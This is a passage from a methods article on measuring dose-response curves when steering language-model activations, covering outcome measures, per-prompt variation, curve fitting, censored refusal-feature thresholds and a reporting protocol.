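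The researchers then fixed the cosine and multiplied the original length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was about 1.8 times as high with a multiplier of 1.0 as with 1.2. The scores for the target concept differed by only about 2.5 percentage points across the multipliers.

The best length may be greater still, because 1.2 was the largest multiplier tested. Ordinary addition lengthens a state by 40% if the state starts at right angles to the added vector and ends at a cosine of 0.7 with it. The benefit of extra length was also inconsistent, because restoring the original length after adding the same vector at every token made little difference.

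Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more capacity to represent the rest of the context. Another possible explanation is that later layers read a normalised copy of the stream. Extra length therefore doesn't enlarge their outputs, and those outputs change the longer state proportionally less. This might help by limiting how much later layers can change the stream in response to an unusual state.

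Plotting the average cosine and the average change in length at each dose would show whether two steering methods with similar effects on a concept are making the same intervention.

### What each outcome measure can miss

Studies of steering strength also differ in what they measure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list earlier work that tracked next-token probabilities, logit differences, the presence of a concept and ratings of a trait. Each measure can miss a change that another would reveal:

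| Measure | A change it can miss |
|---|---|
| Logit difference (log-odds) between "dog" and "cat" | "Elephant" becomes far more likely than both |
| Log-odds of "dog" against all other tokens | The lost probability moves from "cat" to a punctuation mark |
| Probability of "dog" | A fall from 0.1% to 0.0001% |
| Rank of "dog" | A fall from 90% to 51%, which leaves it in first place |
| KL divergence | Whether "dog" became more or less likely |
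| Share of texts in which a judge finds dogs | The texts still mention dogs but no longer make sense |

Researchers have compared several of these measures in activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing many measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers it to the share of predictions that change. In that paper's task, the logit of the right name averaged about 3.5 higher than that of the wrong one, which gives odds of about 33 to 1. On a prompt with this lead, an intervention that removed 80% of it would reduce the odds to about 2 to 1. The right name would still be the top prediction, so counting changed predictions would give an effect of zero.

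The choice between probability and logit difference can also change which part of a model appears to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on a test of factual recall. Probability gave more weight to the last token of the subject than logit difference did. The ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference with one way of altering the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with another. The paper also argues that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If the answer's probability is already close to zero, a component that lowers it further has almost no visible effect.

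A linear probability axis has the same problem with suppression, as with the flat ends of Davies's curves. The table shows how four probabilities of "dog" would look on an axis 10 centimetres high:

| Probability | Height on the graph | Log-odds against all other tokens | Average number of samples per "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 cm | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1 mm | −4.6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 mm | −6.9 | 1,000 |
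| 0.0001% | 0.0001 mm | −13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The lower three points all look like zero, but reducing the probability of "dog" from 90% to 1% lowers its log-odds by 6.8, while reducing it from 90% to one in a million lowers them by 16.0.

A log-odds axis, in turn, can make a change look more important than it is in practice. A fall from 0.1% to 0.0001% is about as large in log-odds as a fall from 50% to 0.1%, but someone reading a few answers would notice only the second. Showing probability and log-odds side by side avoids both mistakes. For complete answers, the preference and utility log-odds of Xu and colleagues also show whether the prepared answers are still likely.

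### Curves for one prompt and for many

Pharmacologists distinguish graded from quantal dose-response curves. A graded curve shows the size of the response in one subject, such as an animal's heart rate at each dose. A quantal curve shows the share of subjects that have an all-or-nothing response, such as falling asleep. Each animal is either asleep or awake, but the share asleep can rise smoothly because some animals need a higher dose than others. The steepness of a quantal curve therefore depends on how similar the subjects are, and it doesn't show how suddenly each one responds.

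In steering experiments, the prompts are the subjects. Suppose that ten prompts each give "dog" a probability of 0.9. As the dose rises, the probability drops to 0.1 at a dose of 1 on one prompt, at a dose of 2 on another, and so on up to 10. The mean then falls by 0.08 at each step. If the probability instead faded by 0.08 per step on every prompt, the mean would be exactly the same:

| Dose | Mean probability in both cases | Prompts below 0.5 if each drops suddenly | Prompts below 0.5 if all fade together |
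|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 |

The number of prompts below 0.5 rises gradually when each prompt drops suddenly, and jumps when all the prompts fade gradually. An experiment that reports only how often the top token changes could therefore make a sudden effect look gradual or a gradual effect look sudden.

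Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't solve this, because the mean log-odds of the ten sudden prompts also fall in equal steps. Showing each prompt's curve helps, as does shifting the curves so that their midpoints line up before averaging them. Either method would preserve the shapes of both sudden drops and slow declines.

### When prompts respond in opposite directions

A vector's effect can also differ in sign from prompt to prompt. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this with two-option questions from 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each dataset, they built a difference-of-means vector for a behaviour and added it at the last token, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they recorded the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of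 the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope steerability.

Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset. Every dataset had some questions with a negative slope, meaning that the vector made the behaviour less likely, and in several datasets almost half of the questions did. An average would hide this split. If half the questions had a slope of 2 and half had a slope of −1, the average of 0.5 would make the vector look weak but useful. In some datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them negative, so those reversals weren't just small variations around zero.

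In many datasets, much of the variation in a vector's effect came from the format of the question. When Tan and colleagues built the vectors, they balanced how often the target answer was "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No". But a vector often still worked better when the target answer had a particular label, and that label differed between datasets. Plotting a separate curve for each format would reveal these differences.

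They also built vectors with one set of instructions and applied them with another. The slopes under the old and new instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average under the new instructions. The slope of a straight line can't show where an effect plateaus or peaks.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for ways to predict which vectors will be reliable, using 36 datasets and the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Rewording the training prompts changed the vectors' directions, but overall performance stayed similar.

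*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to conflict with this result. Across 50 behaviours, it found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations were and how strongly the steered text showed the trait. The two results may be compatible, because a large gap doesn't guarantee good separation if the examples also vary a lot. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a vector might reliably shift the choice between two answers but have little effect on open-ended text.

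### What to fit and report

When the log-odds of a token on one prompt follow a straight line, two numbers describe the response:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = k(\delta-m)$$

Here $\delta$ is the dose, $k$ is the slope, and $m$ is the midpoint, the dose at which the token has a probability of 50%. The probability moves between 10% and 90% over a change in dose of $4.4/|k|$. This measure of steepness is easy to compare with the spacing of the grid because both are in units of dose.

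If the probability levels off above 0% or below 100%, the curve also needs a floor $L$ and a ceiling $U$:

$$p(\delta) = L+\frac{U-L}{1+e^{-k(\delta-m)}}$$

The midpoint is now halfway between the floor and the ceiling. Drug researchers plot this four-parameter logistic curve against the logarithm of the concentration, as in *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling* (2026). Steering doses can be zero or negative, so the formula above uses the dose itself. The drug study also allowed for curves that rose where the researchers expected a fall. The same precaution is sensible in steering when some prompts respond in reverse.

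The pharmacological version is closely related to the Hill function, which dates from 1910. *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) notes that a high steepness parameter turns this function into a sharp step, and warns that large screening experiments often produce curves that change direction. Neither a logistic curve nor a Hill function can describe a token whose probability rises and then falls, like "cat" in the three-token example. For such a token, it is better to report the peak probability and the dose at which it occurs.

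An estimate of the midpoint is only as reliable as the range of doses used to fit it. *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026) fitted Hill functions to measurements at 13 doses of a signalling protein. For one type of cell, the measured curve had no clear S-shape at four hours, and the estimated half-maximal doses were far too low.

Pinto found a similar error at the high end of the range when comparing the same vectors on chat prompts and on prompts that asked the model to work as an agent with tools. With one vector in OLMo-2-7B, the agent response was near its maximum at a dose of 30 but had vanished at 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitted curve put the agent midpoint at 37.1, where the response was already falling. This made the agent midpoint appear 20.4 higher than the chat midpoint, although the measured agent response crossed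 0.5 at a dose 3.6 lower than the chat response did. Pinto excluded the case from the conclusions.

The preprint's main result is a good reason to report the whole curve. At each dose, Pinto divided the effect of steering in the agent setting by its effect in chat. In all five combinations in the main comparison, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. A researcher who tested only one dose could therefore have concluded that the agent setting strengthened steering or that it weakened it, depending on the dose.

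These curves are quantal because Pinto used greedy decoding and scored each output as yes or no. Their steepness is weak evidence of how any single prompt responded.

To estimate uncertainty, Pinto randomly resampled the prompts 10,000 times and refitted the curves each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the agent midpoint was 1.0 higher than the chat midpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.3. This method also suits next-token measurements, because repeating a run on the same prompt gives almost exactly the same probabilities, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. When Pinto tried other curve shapes, the estimated difference in midpoints varied up to threefold, but its sign stayed the same.

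The usable range should appear next to the fitted values. Pinto set the range's upper end at the dose where the vector no longer separated the two settings more than random vectors of the same length did. Researchers studying a single setting could instead use the cross-entropy limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend.

### Threshold doses and features that never reach them

Some studies replace the curve with a single number, the lowest dose that produces a chosen effect. Khan and colleagues used this approach to compare sparse autoencoder features linked to refusal. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream while the model answered 100 safety-related prompts, and defined the threshold dose of feature $f$ as

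$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha,f)-B(0)\ge 0.10\}$$

where $B$ is the share of answers that refuse. The threshold dose is the lowest one that raises refusals by at least ten percentage points. The researchers tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

A feature that hasn't reached the threshold at 20 has an unknown threshold dose, which might be 21 or 200, or might not exist. Statisticians call such a value right-censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive. These are the results for five of the conditions:

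| Model and layer | Features tested | Threshold not reached | Median threshold dose of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | 5 |

The medians leave out the censored features, which makes steering look easier than it was. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, the median for all 100 features would fall between the 50th and 51st lowest threshold doses. Only 54 features have a measured threshold, so that median would be close to the highest measured value. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the median would still be 3. Methods from survival analysis can estimate these medians without discarding the censored features or setting their thresholds to 20.

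The grid also limits precision. A recorded threshold of 5 means that the true threshold is above 3 and at most 5, while a recorded 20 could mean anything above 10. The share of censored features also depends on the size of the effect required. With a larger autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 3% of features were censored when the required rise in refusals was 5 points, and 30% when it was 20 points.

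A threshold dose doesn't imply a categorical effect, because any smooth curve that rises more than ten points crosses the level ten points above its start. The curve here is also an average over 100 prompts.

Khan and colleagues searched for refusals by keyword. In a sample of 160 answers, this method found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Many threshold doses are therefore probably too high. At a strength of 20, the keyword method and the judge agreed on only half of the answers, partly because the model had begun to repeat itself.

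The researchers wanted to predict threshold doses from the autoencoder's weights, without running steering experiments. Features whose directions were close to those of many other features tended to have lower thresholds. This rank correlation was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (−0.55) and weaker in Llama. In Qwen3-8B, it was near zero among the features that reached the threshold.

The weights predicted to some extent how the features ranked by threshold dose, but not the size of those doses. A feature's neighbours may explain this. If two feature directions have a cosine of $c$, adding $\alpha$ of one also moves the residual stream by $\alpha c$ along the other. In the Gemma-2-9B test, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with the average refusal direction than the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. A low threshold dose may therefore partly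 reflect related features that the intervention also activates.

### A short protocol

The following steps would let researchers tell a gradual effect from a sudden one, for a unit such as the dog neuron or for a steering vector.

1. Record the unit's activations on a large sample of ordinary text, along with its natural value on every test prompt. For a vector, record its length, the norm of the stream and the change in angle at each dose.
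2. Test both signs and include doses within the natural range. Suppression at negative doses can't be inferred from promotion at positive ones.
3. Begin with a coarse grid and add doses where the curve changes fastest, until the finer-grid test can separate a slope from a step. Pinto's minimum for estimating a midpoint was five doses that spanned at least a fourfold range and lay on both sides of it. That is too few to rule out a sudden jump.
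4. Repeat the sweep with several random directions of the same length. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses a random vector matched in length as a control for activation patching. For a clamped neuron, other neurons in the same layer are a closer comparison.
5. Save the log-probabilities of all tokens for each prompt and dose, and plot the prompts separately before averaging them. The saved values allow other researchers to calculate a different measure later without repeating the experiment.
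6. Measure cross-entropy on unrelated text at every dose and decide beforehand how large an increase is acceptable. Keep the results beyond that limit, but mark them on the graph.
7. Choose the layer, the vector and the range of doses on one set of prompts, then measure the final curves on another. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for the final test. The held-out prompts should include new wordings and answer formats.
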